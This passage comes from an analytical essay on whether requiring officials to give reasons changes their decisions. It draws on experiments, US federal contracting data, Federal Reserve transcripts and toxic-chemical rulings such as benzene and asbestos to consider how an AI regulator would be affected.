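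Among the professionals who did not have to give reasons, 76% thought the conviction irrelevant, compared with 79% of those who did. Seven of the 143 in the first group thought it clearly or strongly damaging, and none of the 96 in the second did. Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that giving reasons had reduced the weight professionals gave to the conviction, which they call weak evidence. Giving reasons did not reduce the weight lay judges gave to the conviction, which was higher to begin with.

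One weakness of this study is that far fewer professionals replied when they had to write reasons, and the researchers excluded anyone who skipped that part. The judges willing to do the extra work may have differed from the others in ways that an anonymous questionnaire could not reveal. The case also produced very little bias to correct, because most professionals already thought the conviction did not matter.

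Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide an ordinary car accident case and found no effect of sympathy for either side. Some regulators could also be unaffected by sympathy, in which case requiring them to give reasons would not reduce that bias.

Having to give reasons may reduce political bias less than it reduces the influence of dislike. In *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, Chen and Libgober (2023) tested two procedures on a nationally representative sample of ordinary citizens. Participants had to give reasons for their view of a policy, attempt a simple cost-benefit analysis, or do both. Giving reasons seemed to make people more sensitive to the size of a policy's effects, but it did almost nothing to stop them from favouring a policy because their own party had proposed it. Cost-benefit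 analysis did reduce that favouritism, and the benefit seemed to come from attempting the calculation rather than getting it right.

Chen and Libgober suggest that a procedure helps only if it interrupts the thinking that produces the bias. Partisans read evidence in a partisan way, so they can write sincere reasons for a partisan view. If a minister had already decided that an AI company was an enemy, officials who shared that view might also write sincere reasons for it. Asking them for rough estimates of the harm could help, but they would have little basis for the numbers, which others could then easily cite as evidence. Chen and Libgober surveyed members of the public, so their result is only weak evidence about officials.

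### Reasons that somebody will check

In *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, Stiglitz used economic experiments to separate the effect of having to give reasons from the effect of having those reasons reviewed. Participants had a duty to act in someone else's interest and an opportunity to abuse it. Requiring reasons strongly discouraged abuse, but mainly when the reasons were also subject to reasonableness review. Stiglitz later built this work into a book, *The Reasoning State* (2022). The law professor Kevin Stack, in *Putting Agency Reason-Giving to the Test*, reads the book's experiments as showing that people keep closer to what the law requires when they know that someone will review their reasons.

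If that holds for AI regulators, the gaps in court review matter a lot. A court would probably review a European Commission request to withdraw a model, so Commission officials would have a motive to keep to the purpose of the AI Act. American export control orders are mostly exempt from such review, and requiring the Commerce Department to publish its reasons might change little by itself. However, Stiglitz's participants faced a temptation to serve themselves, so the experiments are weaker evidence about honest officials who are unsure how dangerous a model is.

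One of Liu's experiments also suggests that publicity alone is not enough to change how judges rule. Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their rulings and reasons, with the judges' names removed. About 64% of them awarded full compensation, compared with 62% of judges who were not told this. However, only about 50 judges took part, and a tougher audience, such as a national newspaper, might have had more effect.

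Some people behave better when they have to explain themselves, even to a reader who can do nothing to them. Xiao (2012), in *Justification and Cooperation*, ran games with 334 participants in which a player could earn more by lying. A computer chose how two players would split some money: $10 and $2, $7 each, or $5 and $9. Only the first player saw the choice, and the money was split however that player reported. In one version, the second player could either trust the first player to report honestly or refuse to take part, which gave both players $4.

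An uninvolved participant always saw the truth and the report. In half the sessions, the first player also had to write that person at least two explanations. When the second player had trusted the first and the true split was $7 each, 63% of first players who did not have to explain lied to get $10, compared with 39% of those who had to explain.

That was the only clear difference in six comparisons, so it could partly be luck. But it appeared where Xiao expected it, in the situation where a selfish lie was hardest to excuse. When the true split was $5 and $9, only about a quarter of the players who had to explain thought the reader expected them to tell the truth, and having to explain made no clear difference. Xiao concludes that having to explain makes people more likely to do what they think their audience wants.

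An official who owned shares in an AI company would know that readers disapproved, and might behave better if required to give them written reasons. Readers disagree, however, about whether a worrying but ambiguous test result justifies withdrawing a model. The official may then try to satisfy whichever audience matters most, as the advertising staff did when they adjusted their use of data to their supervisors' tastes.

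Stack points out that Stiglitz did not test whether giving a reason in one case constrains the official in the next, which is the benefit Schauer's theory predicts. A laboratory experiment also cannot reproduce a career in an agency. *Empty Reasons?* (Stiglitz 2025) later studied real federal contracting officials.

### More trust in doubtful decisions

Stiglitz also showed the decisions from these experiments to observers, some in the position of a regulated company and others third parties. *Reasoning Dividends*, a chapter of Stiglitz (2022), reports that both the decision itself and the procedure around it increased trust. People therefore trusted a decision more because it came with reasons, not only because having to give reasons had improved it. According to Stack, the increase in perceived quality was largest when the decision looked dubious.

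One harmless interpretation is that an explanation helps most when a sound decision looks odd, because a decision that already looks sensible has little room to improve in people's eyes. If a regulator blocked a popular model because of a flaw that users could not see, an explanation ought to raise their opinion of the decision.

But reasons might also make poor decisions look better than they are. In a hypothetical example, people rate their trust in a well-supported decision at 7 out of 10 and in a badly supported one at 3. When reasons are given, the ratings rise to 7.5 and 5. The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.5, so the bad decision is harder to spot, and journalists and legislators would have less cause to question it.

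This would be a bigger problem for AI than for many other fields, because few outsiders can check a capability evaluation. A regulator that had relied on a weak benchmark could publish a fluent account of it and gain trust it did not deserve. Readers would get little warning from the writing itself, since the judges in the other experiments wrote respectable opinions while irrelevant facts were influencing their decisions. A government that judged its reason-giving duty by public confidence could therefore conclude that the duty was working while its decisions got worse.

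## Natural experiments in government agencies

Researchers can rarely compare officials who must give reasons with officials who need not, because nearly every important public decision already comes with an explanation. Unexplained decisions are usually minor, so a comparison would confuse the effect of explaining with the effect of the stakes. Stiglitz avoided this problem by studying federal contracting, where Congress had required officials to explain some contracts but not similar ones. He knew of no earlier study outside the laboratory that had measured whether giving reasons makes officials follow a statute more closely.

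### A duty that began at $20 million

American agencies must normally let firms compete for government contracts. Since 1984, an agency has had to publish a written justification for most kinds of contract it awards without competition, and another official must approve the justification. Congress introduced this rule to save money and discourage favouritism. It exempted contracts under the 8(a) programme, which helps small businesses whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged. Agencies awarded between $11 billion and $17 billion a year through this programme in the period Stiglitz studied.

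Congress partly closed the exemption after the programme grew and concerns arose about corruption. From 16 March 2011, officials could award an 8(a) contract worth more than $20 million without competition only if they published a justification, while smaller contracts still needed none. In the justification, they had to describe what the agency needed, cite the legal exception that allowed the award, and state that the award was in the agency's interest and the price was fair.

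The rules on when officials had to hold a competition stayed the same. For firms owned by individuals, officials had to hold one for any contract above $4 million ($6.5 million in manufacturing) unless they did not expect two eligible firms to bid at a fair price. They never had to hold one for firms owned by a Native American tribe or an Alaska Native corporation. Any change in behavior on large contracts after March 2011 should therefore come from the duty to explain, not from a stricter legal test.

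### Comparing large contracts with small ones

Stiglitz could not simply compare large contracts before and after the rule, because officials might have been turning to competition anyway. So he used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group the rule affected and subtracts the change in a similar group it did not affect. The following invented figures show how it works.

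| Contracts competed | Before March 2011 | After March 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million or less | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| More than $20 million | 60% | 90% | +30 points |

Small contracts rose by 5 points without any new duty, so the method assumes that large ones would also have risen by 5 points without it and attributes the remaining 25 to the duty. The estimate's accuracy depends on this assumption, which researchers call parallel trends.

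Stiglitz applied the method to 2,461 new contracts that agencies signed between January 2007 and September 2015, all large enough for the normal rules on competition to apply. Their average value was about $11 million. The table shows his estimates, in percentage points, of how much the duty raised the share of contracts that agencies opened to competition.

| What the estimate allows for | All contracts | Without those near $20 million |
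|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 25 | 24 |
| Year and agency | 35 | 34 |
| Year, agency, location and type of owner | 31 | 31 |

He also tested the assumption by pretending that the rule had started a year early. If large contracts had already been moving towards competition faster than small ones, this test would have shown an effect. The estimates were between 0 and 7 points, and none was clearly different from zero.

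His second method compared contracts just above $20 million with those just below it. After the rule took effect, the gap in uncompeted awards was about 50 points, and in the years before there was no clear gap. This estimate is the top of the range in his 2021 working paper, which put the fall in uncompeted awards at 35 to 50 points.

The comparison at the threshold works only if contracts fall on either side of it more or less by chance. An official with a weak case for skipping competition could cut a $20.5 million contract to $19.9 million to avoid having to justify that choice in writing. Uncompeted awards would then cluster just below the threshold and be scarce just above it, making the duty look more effective than it was. Stiglitz's formal tests in 2021 showed no clear sign of this after the rule took effect, but in the version he published in 2025, he reports that sophisticated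 entities did sort their contracts around the threshold. The difference-in-differences result still holds in the published article, and the estimates that leave out contracts near $20 million hardly differ from the others. The 50-point figure is now hard to rely on, so the working paper's estimates of roughly 25 to 35 points are safer to use.

Stiglitz takes the sorting as further evidence that the duty mattered, since nobody would try to avoid a meaningless formality. It also shows how people avoid a duty that starts at a fixed threshold. The effect was weaker when officials raised a contract above the threshold by adding work to it later. An AI company might similarly train a model just below a computing threshold, or release a modest model and upgrade it in steps.

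### Fewer awards, and different winners

The number of large awards fell by about 54% compared with what the trend in small ones would predict. That estimate rests on only 36 data points, but it changes the interpretation of the rise in competition. Suppose agencies would have made 100 large awards without the rule and competed 50 of them. If they made 46 with the rule and the competed share rose by 35 points to 85%, they would compete about 39 and award 7 without competition. The competed share would rise even though agencies competed fewer contracts, because most of the uncompeted awards had disappeared.

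Stiglitz could not tell whether the missing awards were favours nobody could defend in public or sound purchases officials abandoned because of the paperwork. Delay is another possible cause. In *Assessing the Impact of Requiring Justification and Approval Review for Sole Source*, Moore, Cox and colleagues (2012) raised the concern that the rule would hold up awards.

The mix of winning firms also changed. The share of large awards going to firms with tribal owners fell by about 35 percentage points relative to small awards. The share going to firms based in or around Washington rose by about 21 points, although a simpler calculation found almost no change. Stiglitz suggests that firms near the capital have easier access to lawyers who know such procedures. Tribal firms may have lost more because officials had never needed a reason to award them contracts without competition, or because a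 larger share of their contracts was hard to justify.

An AI regulator could produce a similar shift without meaning to. If its officials need detailed material to support a published decision, they will find it easier to approve a model from a company that can afford to prepare hundreds of pages of test results. A small developer with an equally safe model might wait longer.

### Other explanations for the fall

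The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also examined compliance with the rule. Its report *Federal Contracting* (2012) found that agencies made 14 uncompeted awards above $20 million in the first year or so, and only three had the required justification. In the other cases, officials were unaware of the rule or confused by it. Officials who did not know about the rule could not have opened contracts to competition because of it, so either it strongly deterred uncompeted awards by those who did know, or something else also increased competition.

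The Defense Department's uncompeted awards above $20 million fell from 27 in the 2009 fiscal year to 4 in 2013, according to GAO's *Contract Management* (2014). When auditors asked why, officials overwhelmingly pointed to another cause, a department-wide push for competition, according to GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2016). Officials in almost half of the offices also mentioned smaller budgets or needs, which kept most of their contracts below the threshold.

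Stiglitz's method would remove the effect of a general push for competition if the push changed large and small contracts equally, but not if managers concentrated on the largest contracts, where competition could save the most money. The new duty may also have been one reason for the push. The officials' account therefore weakens the case for an effect of 25 to 35 points but does not overturn it. Some of that effect may have come from their managers' push.

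### What contracting can and cannot tell an AI regulator

Stiglitz's study is the best evidence from a real agency that a duty to give reasons changes what officials do, but the behavior that changed was easy to observe, since anyone can look up whether an agency held a competition. Congress had also made clear that it preferred competition, so Stiglitz could treat more competition as following the statute more closely. An AI regulator has no equivalent measure, because a higher share of blocked models could mean that officials had become either more careful or more timid, and the records would not show which.

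The study also measured fidelity, not the quality of the contracts. On other federal contracts, wider advertising has lowered prices by about 6% but made cost overruns 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely. In one of GAO's examples, the Army replaced a ten-year uncompeted contract worth $397 million with a competed four-year one worth $140 million. The annual cost fell from about $40 million to $35 million, but the figures do not show whether the Army got the same service.

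The study also cannot detect whether officials held competitions just to avoid writing a justification. Some officials probably knew from experience that a particular firm would do the job best but found this hard to prove on paper. If they held a competition instead, it counts as a success in the statistics. It might have been one, since an official who favours a friend's company also believes that the company is best.

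Officials could also avoid having to give reasons by holding a competition for the contract. Stiglitz calls this a "comply-or-explain" requirement, because officials had to explain only the choice that the law discouraged. The contracting evidence suggests that an AI regulator would restrict fewer models if it had to publish reasons only for restrictions. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how many of the abandoned restrictions were justified.

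Finally, besides giving reasons, officials had to get approval from someone else, who had to be more senior for larger contracts, and publish the document. Any of these requirements could have deterred them. In Stiglitz's laboratory games, reasons seemed to discourage abuse mainly when somebody reviewed them, which would make the approval an important part of the effect.

### Settings where officials stopped giving reasons

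If the duty reduced uncompeted awards, removing it should increase them. Congress did something close to this when it raised the Defense Department's threshold for requiring a justification from $22 million to $100 million, effective 17 March 2020. The department made 159 uncompeted awards above $22 million in fiscal years 2016 to 2021, and GAO's *DOD Small Business Contracting* (2022) shows that 105 of them came on or after that date. The rate rose from about one a month to nearly six. All 105 were worth $100 million or less, so none needed a justification.

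The timing is consistent with an effect, but GAO had no comparison group, and the change came just as the pandemic began to disrupt government purchasing. Uncompeted awards had also been rising steadily since 2016, when there were six. Competed awards rose too, from 100 in 2016 to a peak of 186 in 2020. Some of the increase in uncompeted awards may therefore have come from the department buying more overall, although competed awards grew much more slowly.

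Immigration appeals look like a more serious test, because a person's safety can depend on them. In 2002 the Justice Department let the Board of Immigration Appeals uphold an immigration judge's decision without giving substantial reasons of its own. Stiglitz considered this a less clean experiment than contracting, where he could separate the affected decisions from the rest and easily compare their outcomes. The department also let single members decide many more appeals and reduced the size of the board, so if the board then rejected more people, the cause might be the missing reasons, the shorter time spent on each case or the change of members.

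Accuracy is hard to measure here too, because the government seldom learns what happened to someone it deported. Even if a reform made a cleaner natural experiment, researchers could count approvals and refusals but not tell which were mistakes.

### What Federal Reserve officials said once outsiders could read it

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, has recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff erased the tapes afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes before erasing them and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and then all future ones after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their discussions were private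 with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

Publishing a transcript differs from giving reasons, since members did not have to defend the final decision any more fully than before. But it tests the closely related worry that experts will think differently if they expect outsiders to read their deliberations. Greenspan had told Congress that publicity would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" because members would stop trying out half-formed ideas.

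In 2008, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage compared the two periods and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair. Dissenting votes by the Fed's governors, who work in Washington, also became rarer. The governors cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but 4 of 76 from 1994 to 2013, when the presidents of the regional reserve banks cast the rest. This is what Prat's theory predicts for experts who are unsure of their own ability, but a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes, such as a calmer economy that gave members less to argue about.

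Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared new members with experienced ones. Both groups sat in the same meetings and faced the same economy, but newcomers had more reputation to build, so publicity should have affected them more. They used software to sort each member's words into topics and measured how members' contributions changed after 1993.

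The effect depended on the part of the meeting. In the opening discussion of the economy, for which members can prepare, newcomers used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers interpreted this as discipline, meaning that members prepared more. In the more spontaneous discussion that followed, about what to do with interest rates, newcomers interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity.

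To compare the effects of discipline and conformity, Hansen and colleagues built a measure of influence similar to the method search engines use to rank web pages. A member scored highly if colleagues later talked about the topics she had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially over Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity.

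That conclusion is reasonable, but influence is an indirect measure of quality. Colleagues may take up a topic because it is important or because it is safe to discuss on the record. The greater use of numbers is also ambiguous. Newcomers may have arrived better informed, or they may have replaced impressions they found hard to defend with statistics that nobody would mock five years later. Either change would put more numbers in the transcript of a meeting about an AI model, but only the first would bring more careful testing.

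### Disagreement as evidence

*Reading the Room with AI* (Ortiz and Rodrigo, 2026), a paper by economists at the Spanish bank BBVA, tests whether the disagreement that members stopped expressing had any value. It uses an index of hidden dissent, which estimates disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the kind of language dissenting members use. In the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.43 before the change to 0.24 after it. Disagreement had been declining since the early 1980s, however, so the publication of transcripts cannot explain the whole fall.

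The published minutes also became less sensitive to what was said in meetings. Before the change, a rise of 0.10 in the transcript score went with a rise of about 0.055 in the minutes score, compared with about 0.034 afterwards. Officials therefore seem to have disagreed less openly in meetings and passed on a smaller share of that disagreement to the public.

The disagreement that did reach the minutes still helped forecast economic growth. Ortiz and Rodrigo forecast the range of possible growth over the following year from 123 public data series. Adding the disagreement recorded in the minutes reduced the forecasting loss, a measure of error, by about 4%. When recorded disagreement was high, growth tended to exceed what the public data implied. Adding the committee's statement of whether the risks to growth were balanced did not improve the forecast.

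The gain in forecast accuracy is small, and forecasts of economic growth are far easier to check than judgments about the danger of an AI model. The same index calculated from the transcripts did not improve forecasts over the shorter period they cover, so it is unclear why the minutes did better. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can lose information by publishing only an agreed conclusion. Fed minutes use phrases such as "several participants" to show how widely members held a view without naming the speakers. An AI regulator could similarly report that most of its testers thought a model was safe and two did not.

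### Scoring the analyses that agencies publish

The explanations themselves are another body of evidence. Since the early 1980s, presidents have required agencies to analyse the likely effects of major rules before issuing them. For a rule with an annual effect of $100 million or more, an agency must explain what problem it is trying to solve, consider alternatives and estimate the benefits and costs. About 2% of the 14,795 rules that agencies published from 2008 to 2013 met that threshold.

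The best-known scoring project is the Regulatory Report Card, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University designed and scores. Mercatus is a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation and has received large donations from foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch. On each question, a score of 0 means that the analysis had nothing relevant, and 5 means that it was fairly comprehensive. The table shows average scores from the Mercatus Center's *How “Expert” Are the Expert Agencies?* for 108 major rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2012.

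| Subject of the analysis | Named it | Gave a theory of its cause | Gave evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result the agency wanted | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| The problem the agency wanted to solve | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

In 2009, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed new labels for dangerous chemicals. It listed the injuries and illnesses that it expected the labels to prevent and estimated a reduction of 1%. Mercatus found no evidence for that figure, or for the assumption that workers would become more careful after reading the labels.

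Scores fall from left to right in both rows, probably because naming a goal is easy and proving that a rule will achieve it is hard. A hostile scorer might mark every agency down, but that alone would not explain the decline. An AI regulator should expect the same pattern in its own reasons. It can say in one line that a restriction will reduce the risk of cyberattacks, but it may be impossible to show by how much.

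The scores are weaker evidence about the quality of decisions, because they depend on what an agency wrote down. The labelling rule may have been good if inspectors knew from long experience that workers ignored the old labels. If agencies tried to raise their scores, they would probably write more about effects they could measure, and some would collect better evidence.

Courts can also push agencies to improve their analysis. *Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Bull and Ellig, 2017) covers 42 cases in which judges assessed some part of an agency's analysis. Bull and Ellig found that judges had competently identified serious flaws, without a clear bias for or against regulation, and that agencies often improved their analysis after losing. They also found the rulings highly inconsistent, which they blamed on the vague legal test. Ellig worked at Mercatus, and both authors wanted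 Congress to strengthen this kind of review, so they had a stake in finding judges capable of it.

An agency that loses in court can write a better analysis and then issue the same rule, so an improved document does not prove that the decision improved. In *Empirical Analysis and Administrative Law*, Coglianese (2002) explains that to prove improvement, researchers would have to compare the costs and benefits of rules made under a procedural requirement with those of rules made without it, and estimate what agencies would otherwise have done. Random assignment would provide the best evidence, but governments are seldom willing to randomly apply different procedures to similar cases.

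Even that comparison can mislead when the only figures come from the agencies. If the requirement leads officials to estimate benefits more generously, their rules will appear better even though the effects stay the same. Researchers would need to later measure what each rule achieved. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed the American and European evidence in 2008 and called the link between analysis and policy decisions tenuous.

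## How health and environmental regulators have explained decisions on uncertain science

Agencies' published analyses rarely show what persuaded the officials. For a few decisions about pollution and toxic chemicals, scholars have interviewed the officials or read their internal papers, so we can compare the public reasons with the private ones. Most of these cases are American, and scholars tended to choose them because something had gone wrong. The cases are therefore more useful for learning how a duty to give reasons can distort a decision than for estimating how often it does.

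### Policy choices presented as science

A laboratory can show how many mice develop nasal tumours after high doses of formaldehyde, but not what low doses do to people. An experiment sensitive enough to detect the rare effects of low doses would need millions of animals. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions like this, which people can ask scientists but science cannot answer. A regulator that sets a limit for a chemical has to fill dozens of such gaps with assumptions, and its choices depend partly on how cautious it wants to be.

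In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, Wagner (1995) argued that American agencies routinely presented these policy choices as scientific findings, sometimes without noticing. Wagner put much of the blame on the courts, which expected a detailed technical explanation of every part of a standard but usually deferred to the agency once a question looked scientific. Judges felt more able to dispute a limit if an official justified it by a preference for caution than by pages of toxicology. Technical language also kept most of the public out of the consultation. Companies and campaign groups rarely exposed the practice, because they too preferred to argue about science.

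The clearest example is the EPA's 1979 limit on ozone in the air. The agency's scientists could not agree on a figure, and the defensible options ran from 0.08 to 0.25 parts per million. One senior official wanted to keep the existing limit of 0.08, while White House staff worried about the cost. The agency's head, Douglas Costle, chose 0.12 and later called the choice a "value judgment". The published explanation contained 15 pages of scientific justification and four sentences on the economic effects. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit, finding that the agency had weighed the relevant studies rationally.

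Costle would probably have reached the same compromise without a duty to publish reasons, because the pressure came from the White House. The duty seems to have led him to hide his real reason without changing his decision, which is the problem O'Neill described. The statute was also partly to blame, because the EPA read the Clean Air Act as forbidding it to consider cost when setting these limits, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in 1980. Costle therefore could not lawfully have given cost as a reason. An AI regulator whose statute mentioned only danger would be similarly tempted to hide its real reason if it were reluctant to withdraw a model that millions of people used.

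The EPA's first air standards suggest what can happen when a regulator explains less. The agency set them quickly in 1971, before the courts required long consultations and detailed replies to comments. They included an ozone limit of 0.08, but by 1978 the agency had a "new understanding" of the main study behind that limit and no longer thought it needed to be so strict. A fuller explanation in 1971 might or might not have exposed the problem with the study, but it would have given outside scientists more to check.

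Conrad (2003), in *The Reverse Science Charade*, accepted that Wagner had described a real practice but said agencies also do the opposite, exaggerating the limits of science to justify a policy they already favour. For example, regulators had long made limits ten times stricter to allow for differences between animals and people. Newer computer models could estimate how much of a chemical reached a person's organs, and scientists could test those models against measurements. Conrad was a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association whose members often wanted agencies to replace cautious assumptions with data. His point still applies to AI, where testers may be able to answer next year a question they cannot answer now. A regulator that treated such a question as purely one of policy might stop looking for evidence.

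Another weakness of Wagner's argument is that it relies on accounts of individual decisions without comparing them with similar decisions that no court could review, so it cannot show how much of the charade came from the courts. Politics alone can produce the same behavior, as in congressional hearings in 1997, which involved no judge. According to Resources' *What the Science Says*, the EPA's head, Carol Browner, defended new air standards there as merely reflecting "the science", and her opponents answered by quoting scientists who disagreed.

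### Benzene and the demand for a number

Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to presume that carcinogens have no safe level and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. It therefore never asked for comments on whether exposure at 10 parts per million was dangerous. OSHA's written explanation was 184 printed pages long, but much of it was about exposures far above the old limit.

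Employers challenged OSHA's benzene rule, which would have required about $266 million of investment and reduced the exposure of about 35,000 workers. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four. OSHA had argued that the science was too uncertain to say at what level benzene became unsafe. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk, and called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". Wagner notes that OSHA was the only one of the agencies to admit so frankly that nobody could measure cancer risks precisely.

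The ruling required less precision than agencies later supplied. The leading opinion said that the need to find a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket". Justice Powell, who provided one of the five votes, thought an agency could still act when no known method would produce a reasonable figure. Justice Rehnquist, another of the five, objected instead that Congress had given OSHA too little guidance, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. Agencies nevertheless concluded that they needed numbers. Wagner cites the law professor Howard Latin, who found that agencies felt obliged to publish estimates even when they had little confidence in them. Wagner also cites Thomas McGarity, who wrote that OSHA knew its estimates could vary a millionfold depending on the model.

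This is the closest thing to substitution in the historical record. Officials gave weight to figures they distrusted because they expected a court to want them. The evidence is still indirect, because quantified risk assessment was also spreading through government for other reasons, including White House pressure to justify the cost of rules.

When OSHA issued the benzene limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, its risk estimates supported the original decision. It estimated that benzene would cause about 95 leukaemia deaths among every 1,000 people exposed to 10 parts per million for a working lifetime, compared with about 10 at the new limit. If OSHA had not had to defend its reasons in 1980, the lower limit would have applied years earlier. The health researchers William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths,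 a range that shows how imprecise estimates were even for one of the best-studied industrial chemicals. But without the need to defend its reasons, OSHA would also have applied its "lowest achievable" policy to other substances, and some of those rules might have cost a great deal and protected few people.

The ruling also affected cases in which experts were worried but could not quantify the risk. A Justice Department brief describes how OSHA reconsidered its rules on dust in cottonseed mills. The medical experts agreed that the dust was more than a nuisance because its biological effects resembled those of textile-mill dust, which causes lung disease. OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify exposure limits. The experts had unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers, partly to collect the missing evidence. OSHA required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit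 upheld them in 1987. If a red team is alarmed but there is no reliable measure of the risk, an AI regulator could similarly allow a release on condition that the company monitors and reports misuse.

### The asbestos ban

In 1989 the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer. It relied on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which allowed the agency to act against an "unreasonable risk" but required it to use the least burdensome measure that gave adequate protection. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it counted future lives for less than present ones, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

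In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the EPA's asbestos ban. The EPA had compared a total ban with no further regulation, but had not calculated how many lives lesser measures, such as stricter workplace controls, would save. It had refused to weigh the dangers of substitute materials, some of which were known to cause cancer. Although asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, it had counted only the lives saved over the next 13 years and listed the rest as "unquantified benefits". For asbestos pipe, this left three lives saved at a cost of up to $227 million. The judges said that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but that the agency could not use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost.

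For years, many environmentalists and officials believed that no agency could satisfy a court that demanded cost-benefit analysis. In *Unreasonable Risk*, Rothschild (2023) used internal EPA documents to argue that they were wrong. EPA officials had left out the risks to the general population, excluded some known illnesses, and assumed that protective equipment would shield workers, although many of the agency's own experts disagreed. They had also refused to put a monetary value on the lives saved. Rothschild argues that the benefits would have exceeded the costs if the EPA had used the information and methods it already had.

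On this account, the EPA lost because it left out numbers that the science could have supported. That is the reverse of what Wagner described, and it suggests that a court can be right to reject a poor explanation of a good decision. Rothschild's documents are strong evidence of what officials thought, but it is uncertain whether the same judges would have accepted a better analysis.

For the next 25 years, the EPA did not try to ban another chemical already on the market. Its officials told Congress's auditors that, after the ruling, they would probably not attempt comprehensive bans under the same power. In 2016 Congress stopped the EPA from considering cost when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. To win Republican votes, Democrats agreed that federal decisions would override many state restrictions. Rothschild thinks removing cost fixed the wrong problem, because the EPA can still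 underestimate a risk by leaving out some of the people exposed. In 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported.

Without published reasons and a court to review them, the 1989 ban would have taken effect and saved at least the 148 lives the EPA estimated, a figure Rothschild considers far too low. The gain would have been smaller than it might appear, because American use of asbestos had already fallen by about nine tenths since 1973. According to Rothschild, the main cause of delay was the White House budget office, which held up the rule after lobbying by the asbestos industry. Less openness might also have helped the ban's opponents, because officials would have found it easier to give in to this pressure if they never had to publish their evidence.

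Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, is much more critical of quantification than Rothschild is. Boyd argues that quantified risk assessment has mainly restrained agencies, because opponents can always dispute the choice of model. The EPA's reassessment of dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning and some industrial processes, has gone on for more than 30 years, and its estimates of the cancer risk differ by a factor of about a thousand.

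Both could be right about their own examples. Doctors had studied asbestos workers for decades, so a fuller calculation would probably have strengthened the case for the ban. The dispute over dioxin depends heavily on how scientists estimate the effects of low doses from those of high doses, and further calculation did not settle it. The risk that an AI model will help someone kill thousands of people is more like dioxin in this respect, because there is no record of past victims from which to estimate it.

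### Whether review slows regulation down

Lawyers use "ossification" for the claim that court review and other procedures have made it too slow and expensive for agencies to issue rules. McGarity made the best-known case for it in 1992. He argued that agencies cannot predict which detail a judge will object to, and that companies launch "blunderbuss attacks on every detail" of a proposal, so officials over-prepare each rule or avoid making rules at all. One of his examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In 1983 a court overturned its ban on a type of insulation that released formaldehyde, partly because the commission had relied on a single experiment. The commission did not try to regulate another toxic product for the next eight years.

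Some figures support him. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to complete a safety or health standard since 1981, and that the slowest took 19 years. Wagner calculates that by 1987 agencies had acted on fewer than 15% of the toxic substances that might need a science-based limit. They issued about three times as many standards in the same time when the law let them base limits on what the best available technology could achieve. An official can explain what a filter removes far more easily than what a trace of a chemical does to people. An AI law that required developers to use the best available safeguards might be easier to enforce for the same reason, although those safeguards might be stricter or weaker than the danger warranted.

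Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee tested the claim on much larger sets of rules. In 2010 they studied federal rules in progress between 1983 and 2006 and found that extra procedures did not seriously prevent agencies from acting. Rules subject to more procedures often moved faster, although this advantage shrank or reversed for proposals that had been waiting a long time. In 2012 they examined Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990 and called the evidence of ossification mixed and relatively weak. Coglianese had reached a similar view in 2002, noting that courts overturn few rules. William Jordan studied rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back between 1985 and 1995 and found that the agencies still achieved their aims in about four cases out of five.

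The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. The Yackees counted ordinary rules along with important ones, and the law professor Richard Pierce replied that ossification affects the few rules that matter most. The Yackees also timed rules from the published proposal to the final version. The EPA first announced that it was considering action on asbestos in 1979, proposed the ban in 1986 and issued it in 1989, so their method would have missed seven of the ten years. No count of rules can include those that officials never proposed. McGarity described agencies that had lost important cases, but without a comparison group he could not show that those agencies would have done more if they had won.

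The Yackees' results are probably the better guide to how a duty to give reasons affects routine work, while McGarity's cases are probably better for decisions that rest on disputed science and face opposition from a rich company. Decisions to restrict advanced AI models are likely to be few and strongly contested, so McGarity's cases seem more relevant, even though they are weaker evidence.

### From road safety rules to recalls

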